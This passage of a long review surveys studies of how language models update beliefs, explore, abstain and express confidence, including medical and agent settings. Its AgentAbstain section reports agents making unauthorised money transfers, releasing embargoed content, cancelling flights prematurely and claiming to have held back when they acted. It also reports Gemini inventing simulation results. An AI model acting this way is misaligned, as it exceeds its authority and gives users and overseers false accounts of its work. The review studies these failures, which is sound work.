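Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked whether a model's updates follow from its own probabilities. In one example, the model gives probabilities to Shakespeare and to Jane Austen as the next words after "My favourite author is". The researchers also measure how probable the model finds a remark about liking social observers after each name, and how the probabilities of the names change when the remark comes first. By Bayes' rule, the remark should change the logarithm of the odds between the two authors by

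log (probability of the remark given Austen / probability of the remark given Shakespeare)

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between this expected change and the observed one across 6,460 combinations of names, remarks and contexts. Larger models had higher coefficients in nearly every comparison within a model family. Across all the models, the coefficient's correlation with the log of the parameter count was 0.906.

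| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Observed change per unit of expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that updated every belief by a tenth of the correct amount would still have a correlation of 1. The last column shows that the models updated too little. For the largest one, a remark that should multiply the odds by four only about doubled them. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the remarks were much less probable as text than the names. They tested only pretrained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in current chatbots.

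In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied the same coefficient to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as the models played games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs on four of five hidden facts. In two-player games repeated for many rounds, the coefficient for the beliefs read from activations fell below half its starting value by round 10. Llama's updates were about the right size early on but too small later.

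The models also used their information poorly. In one of the games, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. Playing the best reply to the probabilities that the probe decoded from the activations would have earned more than the model's own choices in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96% of the possible improvement. However, these probabilities are easy to estimate from the share of past rounds in which the opponent took each action, and a predictor trained directly on the game history did almost as well as the probe. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models neglected information in their prompts than that they had worked out a belief from it. The prompt asked for a single letter, which left little room to calculate.

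### Updating with reasoning and code

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether reasoning before answering changes the probabilities a model gives. In their invented protein task, the prompt gives the starting probability of each protein type and the exact probability of each measurement result for each type. In one example, four types were equally probable at the start, and the measurement result was 29 times as probable for one type as for the next best match. The correct probabilities for those two were therefore 97% and 3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36% without reasoning, and the correct figures with reasoning.

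Their other task was Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Here the researchers asked the model itself how likely each animal was to produce each answer, combined these probabilities by Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers together.

Without reasoning, all five models tested soon diverged from the correct probabilities on both tasks. The probability they gave to the true answer was eventually more than 30 points below that of an ideal agent choosing its own questions. Reasoning narrowed the gap for all three models that supported it. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in the animal game and matched the ideal agent on the protein task. The models often used thousands of extra tokens to recheck an answer that was already right.

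A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula, so the solver must simulate many random cases. The table shows the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one example.

| Protein type | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
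| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

Without code, Gemini correctly identified simulation as the method to use, but it only described running one and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it ruled out two types that together had a 42% chance of being right. Ruling out a type too early is especially harmful because updating multiplies its current probability, so no later evidence can raise it above zero. With code, the model wrote a correct simulation and nearly matched the reference.

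These results indicate that much of the failure comes from calculation errors, which reasoning and code can correct. But the protein prompts state every probability, as in a bet with known odds, so success on them shows that a model can update its probabilities, not that it can recognize how little it knew beforehand.

A model's consistency also depends on what is in its context. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election at 50% and the chance that somebody else will win at 55%. Anyone who bought a $1 contract on each outcome at those prices would pay $1.05 and collect exactly $1. Such contradictions were common across separate chats, but within a single conversation they fell to 10% of test cases for Gemini and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

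### What a look is worth

Information is worth buying if it might improve a decision by more than it costs. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, separate actions that advance a task from actions that improve the evidence for the next choice. Turning one layer of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube only reveals a hidden side. They give the standard rule, which is to take the evidence-gathering action with the highest value of

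expected value of the later decision − cost of the action

and to commit at once if no such action beats deciding now. As they point out, the rule can rank only the actions that a designer has made available. Their paper argues for building agents this way but reports no experiments.

When the same choice comes up repeatedly, making it can also provide evidence for later choices. Suppose a bettor draws two balls, one after the other, choosing either urn each time and winning a prize for every red ball. Using the known urn twice wins one prize on average. Starting with the unknown urn wins the first prize half the time. After a red ball, the bettor stays with that urn and has a 2/3 chance of winning again, and after a black ball, the bettor switches to the known urn and has a 1/2 chance. The second draw therefore wins 7/12 of the time, so the bettor wins 13/12 prizes on average.

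A single draw from either urn is worth the same, but with repeated draws it is better to start with the unknown urn. Over a very long run, a bettor who learns the unknown mix and then uses the better urn wins 5/8 of the draws. A model that always takes the known urn, as most did in single bets, would win only half.

### Settling too early

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that might hold gold. In one condition, each planet paid out on 25% of visits. In the other, planet X paid out on 75% of visits and planet Y on 25%. Each model played 200 runs of 100 visits in each condition, at each of four sampling settings. The table shows results from the least random setting.

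| Model | Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of visits to one planet | Equal planets: switched after finding nothing | Unequal planets: visits to the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% | 98% |

When the planets have the same payout rate, a model earns just as much on average by sticking to one of them, but it can't know in advance that the rates are the same. A learner that starts by considering every payout rate equally likely would lower its estimate for planet X to 1/3 after one visit without a payout and try planet Y, whose estimate is still 1/2. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices far more evenly.

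On the unequal planets, all three models found gold on about 73 or 74 visits out of 100 at the less random settings. Always choosing the better planet would average 75. No learner could match a player who knows from the start which planet is better, though the researchers describe the models' play as rigid and short of the ideal. The success is also weak evidence of learning. The better planet was always X, and the models almost always visited X first, so a model that ignored its results and kept choosing X would have done just as well.

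Adding randomness to the sampling did not produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini found gold on 50 of 100 visits, no better than choosing by coin toss. Random sampling doesn't favor the option with the least evidence, as useful exploration would. The models had to answer in a single token, so the experiment doesn't show how they would play after reasoning.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in delegation between AI agents. An agent had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In every round, it saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept using it. In many runs, they settled on the worse agent.

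Always choosing the agent with the better record can produce this. Suppose each agent gets one question, and the better agent fails while the worse one succeeds, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. The better agent then never gets another question, so its record stays at 0%. A standard algorithm, the upper confidence bound, avoids this by adding a bonus to each agent's success rate that shrinks as the agent is used more. In one common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of rounds and n is the number of rounds with that agent. After 20 rounds, an agent with 60% correct on 16 questions scores 0.60 + 0.61 = 1.21, while an agent with 50% correct on 4 questions scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72 and gets the next question. In the experiment, this algorithm used the better agent in most rounds.

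The models' mistakes did little harm here, since using the worse agent in all 50 rounds loses only five correct answers on average. The better agent is also hard to identify, because after five questions each it has the better record only about half the time. Even a good learner would therefore end some runs with the worse agent. The models' clearer fault was committing to an agent after a few rounds, when the records gave little indication of which was better. In the study's harder group tasks, prompting agents to balance exploring with using what they knew often worked less well than picking partners at random.

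### Intending to explore

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on a larger search. The models had ten rounds to find the best candidate in each of seven datasets, such as the best mix of ingredients for a chemical reaction. They could test between 3 and 10 candidates per round, and the datasets ranged from a few hundred candidates to about 159,000. The researchers looked up each result in published data.

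No setup beat the best statistical method on average. Removing the chemistry from the prompt, so that the models chose among labels such as "birch" and "Lamborghini", reduced their performance by the equivalent of about one round of data, though the uncertainty in that estimate includes zero.

The researchers used a version of the martingale test that also shows the direction of an error. They plotted each change in belief against the prior belief and measured the slope. A slope of zero is consistent with a coherent learner, a negative slope means that beliefs change too much in response to new data, and a positive slope means that the learner holds too strongly to its earlier view. They used another model to extract each model's beliefs from its written reasoning.

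Noise in such readings makes a coherent learner look as if it overreacts. If a belief stays at 50% but each reading is 40% or 60% at random, a reading of 60% is followed by an average drop of 10 points and a reading of 40% by an average rise of 10, which gives a slope of −1. After Akke and colleagues corrected for this noise, the slopes were still negative for every model and prompt. The first update was about three times as large as later ones.

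This finding seems to conflict with the small updates of the pretrained models and of Gemma without reasoning. The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference. The protein measurement favoured one type by 29 to 1, whereas a few noisy experiments provide little information about thousands of candidates. As Akke and colleagues note, people in card-drawing experiments also overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. But the studies measured beliefs so differently that the methods could also explain the conflict.

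The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts, and their choices of candidates were consistent with their written beliefs. But a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to candidates that were rarer or more different from those already tested, and it was associated with only slightly wider coverage of the search space. The models mostly proposed small variations on candidates already listed in their prompts, and an explicit instruction to explore had no effect.

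The researchers then gave the models a tool that used a statistical method to estimate each candidate's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. The models' stated intent now matched the novelty of their choices on all three measures, but those choices still moved only about halfway toward the ones made by methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models got the data only through the tool, their choices came close to those of one such method. Neither change clearly improved the final results, and on some datasets it may work well to stay close to a good candidate.

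Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are inclined to explore but lack the competence. The tool's effect supports this, because the tool estimated where knowledge was missing. It also did some of the exploring, since a model that chose an uncertainty-seeking setting got a list of candidates that matched that setting. Either way, the models had trouble finding the gaps in the evidence rather than deciding to fill them.

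### Asking the user

The easiest way to get missing information is often to ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 families on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them unclear. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was unclear, most models identified 60% to 80% of the unclear ones. When the models had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification on at most about 5% of them. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made them ask even less often.

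The paper concludes that the models recognise unclear questions but don't act on that recognition. Their recognition was poor, though, and several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions unclear. If a model flagged 70% of the unclear questions and 60% of the clear ones, about 61% of its flags would be correct, compared with 57.5% if it flagged every question. Such a weak signal would justify few clarifying questions. The answering task also called for an answer, and for trivia, a reply that covers each film may be more useful than a clarifying question.

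A model can ask more questions when it is more uncertain and still ask too few. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a helper's instructions, some of them unclear. All three models tested asked more often when their beliefs about which piece the helper meant were more spread out, and almost all their questions named the pieces they might confuse. But only GPT-5 asked often. GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether they chose the right moments, so newer models don't necessarily ask more.

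### Where models play well

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models played much better in three classic psychological tests. They compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people, 120 for each test. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs to make the models less likely to recognise the tests.

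In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money overall because of large penalties, and the other two pay less but make money overall. All five models drew from the good decks more than people did, and four came close to the upper confidence bound algorithm. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must discover whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight consecutive correct matches. DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people, and the other four models did better.

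The Cambridge Gambling Task tests choices under risk, because players know the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player bets part of the current score on a colour. All the models nearly always picked the more common colour. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their score whether the boxes were split 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, while people bet less at worse odds. The study's benchmark is to bet 95% every time, which maximises the expected score. At 6 to 4, that bet multiplies the score by 1.95 with probability 60% and by 0.05 with probability 40%. The average score rises by 19% per round, but over many rounds the typical score falls by more than half per round, so most players who kept making this bet would lose nearly everything.

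The strong results on the Iowa and Wisconsin tests are consistent with the bandit failures, because committing early does little harm in those tests. In the Iowa task, two of the four decks are good, so a player who settles on either one gets a high score. The models favoured one good deck, while people chose the two about equally often, so the same habit of settling early could have produced the models' success. A player who starts with a bad deck sees its penalties and has a reason to switch. In the delegation task, the neglected option was often the better one, and the agent could discover this only by giving up an option that seemed to be working.

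Feedback was also clearer in the card-sorting test, where "incorrect" always means that the guess about the rule is wrong. The best strategy is therefore to keep a rule until it fails and then change it. By contrast, one wrong answer from a delegate that is right 60% of the time shows very little about the delegate. In the biochemical searches, a model could test only a small share of the candidates, so it had to judge which of the others were worth testing. The models in the trivia experiment got no feedback, so they could not learn when they had guessed wrong about which film a user meant.

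Differences between the models explain less. GPT-4o did well on the Iowa task, while the newer GPT-5 still settled too early when delegating. Reasoning helps when the model only has to combine evidence already in the prompt, as in the protein task. In the biochemical searches, where the model had to choose what evidence to collect, reasoning kept its proposals even closer to earlier ones.

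## Medicine, delegated action and human reliance

In most experiments so far, a model that chose badly lost only points or imaginary money. The same failures matter far more when a hospital has a model read scans or a traveller lets an agent cancel and rebook a flight. An error in these settings can easily do enough harm to raise the break-even confidence to 99%.

### Reading scans with the option to decline

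Radiology is a good place to test abstention because doctors who are unsure about a scan normally pass it to a specialist. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a benchmark of hard cases called Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE. The first version had 50 cases and gave one point for an exact diagnosis, half a point for a partly right one and nothing for a wrong one, so a guess could never lower a score. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro in its web version and an average of 57% over three runs at a high reasoning setting.

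RadLE 2.0 followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, and "I don't know" scores 0. The maximum is 2,000 points. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. If every answer carried full confidence, the radiologists would have about 99 more right answers than wrong ones, and the model about 76 more.

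Gemini 3 Pro, rather than Claude Fable 5, had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists. Raw accuracy gives no credit for declining, so a model that guesses can rank first on it but fall behind when confident errors are penalized. The CRASH Lab researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

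A third ranking, the handover index, combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. It needs all three parts. A model that handed over every scan would never misdiagnose anyone, but it would save the radiologists no work. A model that would misread 50 of the 200 scans and handed over 60 at random would pass on only about 15 of its mistakes, but one whose confidence was informative might pass on 40. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on this index. The index suggests that the models differ in how well they recognize their own limits, as they do in their guessing rates on AA-Omniscience, although The Decoder concludes that they lack any sense of those limits.

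The scoring rule is lenient by medical standards, since its break-even confidence is only 50%, as on AA-Omniscience. It may also give models little reason to report moderate confidence. Suppose that at each lower confidence level, too, a right answer gains s points and a wrong one loses s, with s larger at higher levels. A model that is 70% sure then expects 0.7s − 0.3s = 0.4s, which is largest at the top level. The best-scoring strategy would be to claim full confidence in any answer above 50% and decline the rest. A good score would therefore show that a model can tell which cases to answer, but not that its confidence is calibrated.

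### Confidence in each sentence of a report

A hospital could also use a model's confidence to decide which parts of a report a doctor needs to check. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares an ordinary report-writing model with ConRad, a version trained to express calibrated confidence on a scale up to 10. The table shows how many sentences score above a given confidence and their factual precision on GREEN, an automatic measure.

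| Confidence | Original model: sentences | Original model: precision | ConRad: sentences | ConRad: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 6,081 | 0.43 | 4,634 | 0.47 |
| 8 or more | 5,128 | 0.45 | 2,106 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 0.45 | 53 | 0.64 |

The original model's sentences were no more reliable at a confidence of 10 than at 8. ConRad's precision rose with its confidence, so a doctor could use the ratings to decide what to read first. But even ConRad's most confident sentences had a precision of only 0.64, and there were just 53 of them, so no confidence threshold made its reports safe to send out unread.

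Deleting the doubtful sentences would also be a poor solution. If precision is an average over sentences, the 2,528 sentences that ConRad rated 6 or 7 had a precision of about 0.40, so deleting them would discard roughly 1,000 correct statements. The researchers recommend flagging such sentences for human review.

Some medical decisions have no right answer. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), from Penn State, describes a study of which patient leading models would choose when several need a transplant and only one kidney is available. The models expressed much less indecision than people had in earlier studies, and often oversimplified the trade-offs. Someone has to get the kidney, but indecision is a reason for hospital staff to refer the choice to colleagues or a committee, and a model that rarely expresses it will rarely prompt them to do so.

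### Agents that don't stop

An agent that acts on a user's behalf can do harm before anyone reads its answer. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are almost identical, except that one contains a single problem that should make the agent refuse or ask the user. In one example, the user wants a briefing on an approved 2024 policy document, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

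An agent passes a pair only if it does the sound task and stops on the flawed one, so agents that always act or always refuse score 0. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the task passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The table shows the average for all the models and the results for three of them.

| | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Passed both |
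|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first, but Opus 4.7 was the only model that stopped correctly more often than it acted correctly. Newer models did not always stop more reliably. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 points, respectively, on the flawed tasks, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at stopping.

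The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change their environment. About half the tasks asked them to make such a change, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for information. On the flawed versions, the models refused 63.0% of the time when the task involved a change and 62.0% when it did not. By the break-even rule, an action that nobody can undo calls for more certainty than a report that the user can ignore. This comparison is weaker than RiskEval's, because the two groups contain different tasks and some wrong reports are harmful too. But it also suggests that the models' choices barely respond to how much harm an error would do.

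In some tasks, the agent can discover a problem only partway through, when a tool returns a result that should make it stop. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that result and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4 repeated a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification step was missing and still made unauthorised $500 transfers. Three models attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

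Other agents acted before gathering information. When a user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled it before raising the contradiction. Searching for the new flight first would have been like taking the free look at an urn. If a suitable replacement exists 70% of the time, cancelling first strands the user in the other 30% of cases. An agent can avoid this just by changing the order of its steps.

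Liu and colleagues count an agent as abstaining only if it states a refusal or asks a question, which makes the agents look more reckless than they were. In 17.8% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent took no critical action but never told the user that it was declining. That leaves the user waiting but does no direct damage. The agents went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs, and in another 2.6% they acted but claimed to have held back. The last group is the most dangerous because the user has no reason to check for damage.

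An automated pipeline generated the tasks, and each model attempted each one once. Three people rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, so flawed tasks can't account for scores below 60%. Most of the problems were contradictions, missing details or broken tools rather than facts the model had failed to learn. The results therefore show how agents respond to evidence of a problem, and only indirectly how they respond to gaps in their own knowledge.

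### How much risk a model takes

Two models can agree about how dangerous a situation is and still act differently. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate judgments of danger from decisions in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, a University of Florida study. Six models and 100 people did three tasks: steering a drone through a grid of walls in unseen wind, assigning an urgency level to a simulated emergency patient, and dividing money among investments. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive).

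The researchers fitted a curve for each player that gives the expected decision at every level of stated danger, and used its average height to measure the player's attitude to risk. A player that moves steadily from 5 to 1 as the danger rises scores 3, as does one that switches abruptly from 5 to 1 at the midpoint, so they measured sensitivity to danger separately. This design can distinguish a model that underestimates a danger from one that recognises it and goes ahead.

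Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as it was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sensitivity to danger varied more from task to task. The researchers conclude that most of the models have a stable attitude to risk, which would let an operator measure it in one setting and predict it in another. Such predictions still need testing, because an operator who chose Grok 4 for its caution with patients would have got the most aggressive model for flying the drone.

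The evidence has other gaps. In the drone task, the models rated the danger only after the flight was over, so the ratings could reflect how the flight went as well as the beliefs that guided it. The models also gave very similar answers when the researchers repeated the same situation, but a model whose sampling varies little would do this even without anything like an attitude. The analysis also treats a danger rating of 50 the same way whether it describes a well-understood even chance of trouble or a patient about whom the model knows little.

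The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work, and the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) says part of the motive was to align people and AI tools in warfare. But none of the tasks involved combat, so the results provide little direct evidence about military decisions.

The university's article mainly describes a second paper by the same group. In it, the models' attitudes to risk changed significantly after training on human feedback, which supports the group's earlier suspicion that such training shapes them. The group also asked experts to rank models by riskiness from records of their decisions, with the models' names hidden. The lead researcher, Eric Jing Du, described a "significant perceptual gap" between how risky the models seemed and how risky they were (quoted in gHale, 2026, *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*). A hospital that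 picks a model because it seems cautious may therefore get one that takes more risks than expected.

Du told the university that the models varied about as much as people do, whereas the first paper found that they occupied a narrow part of the human range. The two papers may have used different models. Differences among models may also be shrinking, since most of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested roughly follow expected value. But triage nurses aren't given the probabilities needed to calculate expected value.

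### When advice is available, "I don't know" disappears

Hospitals and companies usually plan to have a person check a model's output, which works only if that person remains willing to doubt it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

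The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. The questions were about minor visual details, which rarely appear in online text, and Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments tested how people respond to bad advice, so they do not measure how accurate AI advice usually is.

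In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no access to advice and 6% when they did. In the second, which replaced the live model with its recorded wrong answers, they declined 44% without access and 3% with it. In the other three experiments, half the participants also gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

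| Experiment | Declined, no advice | Declined, advice | Correct, no advice | Correct, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the effect was just as strong. When no money was at stake, the advice reduced the share of correct answers by more than half, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

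Payment helped somewhat in the fourth experiment. Participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, against 5.27 for those without, and they declined to answer more often. But advice was still expensive for them. By my calculation from the table, a paid participant without advice got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, losing about 3 cents over six questions, while one with advice got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents.

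Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But advice also raised people's confidence, which may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. In the third experiment, average confidence rose with advice from 30 to 76 out of 100 when nothing was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was. The break-even confidence was again 50%, so people who were 74% sure were right to answer by their own estimate, and their mistake was in the estimate. Without advice, the paid participants resembled the models in RiskEval in answering despite low confidence. They declined only 21% of the questions, although their average confidence was 38%.

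The researchers argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible because it was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that and got no feedback to tell them. Those whose chatbots usually get such things right had some reason to trust this one. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right, in which case they often should. The danger comes from advice that is usually good but sounds the same when it is bad, because people then have the least reason to check it.

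### Two separate limits

Trained professionals resist bad advice better than the public does, but they still accept some of it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study in *Radiology* led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital. When a model explained its suggestions well, people reading chest scans were more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and expertise protected them more than confidence in their own reading did.

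Professionals also misjudge their own accuracy. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. Such professionals are least reliable as checkers on hard cases, where a model most needs checking.

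Regular use of AI may further weaken people's ability to check its output. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop.

A model can fail to recognize when it is likely to be wrong, and a person can trust its confidence too much. These are separate problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans and is highly confident about 60 of those errors. If radiologists review only the scans that the model marks as uncertain, those 60 errors reach patients, however good the radiologists are. If they review every scan and catch all the errors except half of the confident ones, 30 still reach patients.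 A better-calibrated model would help in both cases, but not if radiologists have stopped paying attention to its confidence.

A model whose confidence is unreliable shouldn't have final authority over high-stakes decisions. Having a person approve its output doesn't make the decision safe unless that person can judge the case independently.

### Where answers are cheap to check

Many uses of language models are much less exposed to these problems because a wrong answer is easy to catch. Suppose again that a right answer earns 1 point and an undetected error loses L points. A check costs k points and misses a share m of the errors, and a detected error costs nothing beyond the check. An answer that is right with probability c is then worth, on average,

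c − k − (1 − c) × m × L

Using the answer beats abstaining if c is at least (mL + k)/(1 + mL). The table uses L = 100 and k = 0.05.

| Share of errors the check misses | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 0% | 5% |

Without any check, the model would need to be 99% sure. A check that misses half the errors barely lowers that threshold, and judging a diagnosis by how convincing the explanation sounds is roughly that kind of check. With a perfect check, a model that is right one time in ten is worth using.

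A computer can check a formal mathematical proof almost perfectly, so a model can guess at proofs without misleading anyone. Software tests catch many programming errors, but only those the tests cover. Agents can get a similar benefit by drafting an email without sending it, or by working on a copy of a file, because the user can then reject a bad result before it does harm.

People can also do the part of a task that a model does badly. In the *Radiology* study, replacing the model's own reading of the images with descriptions written by experts raised its accuracy from 27% to 76%. A radiologist can describe a scan to such a model, get suggested diagnoses, and rule out many of the bad ones by looking at the image. A patient who uploads the same scan to a chatbot can't provide an expert description or check the suggestions against the image.

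Being able to check an answer helps only if people do it. The colour of a cartoon turtle is easy to check by watching the film, and participants in the film experiments were also free to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked for a second source, but with advice on the screen and money at stake, people still got about five out of six answers wrong or left them blank.

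## Remedies in training and in the decision rule

Checking catches errors after a model has made them. Developers can also try to prevent errors by training the model to report its uncertainty and act on it, or by changing only the rule that turns its outputs into a choice.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

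Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward by subtracting the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

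| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence also rewards choosing the most likely answer.

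Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and the average calibration error on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other sets |
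|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 24 points |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

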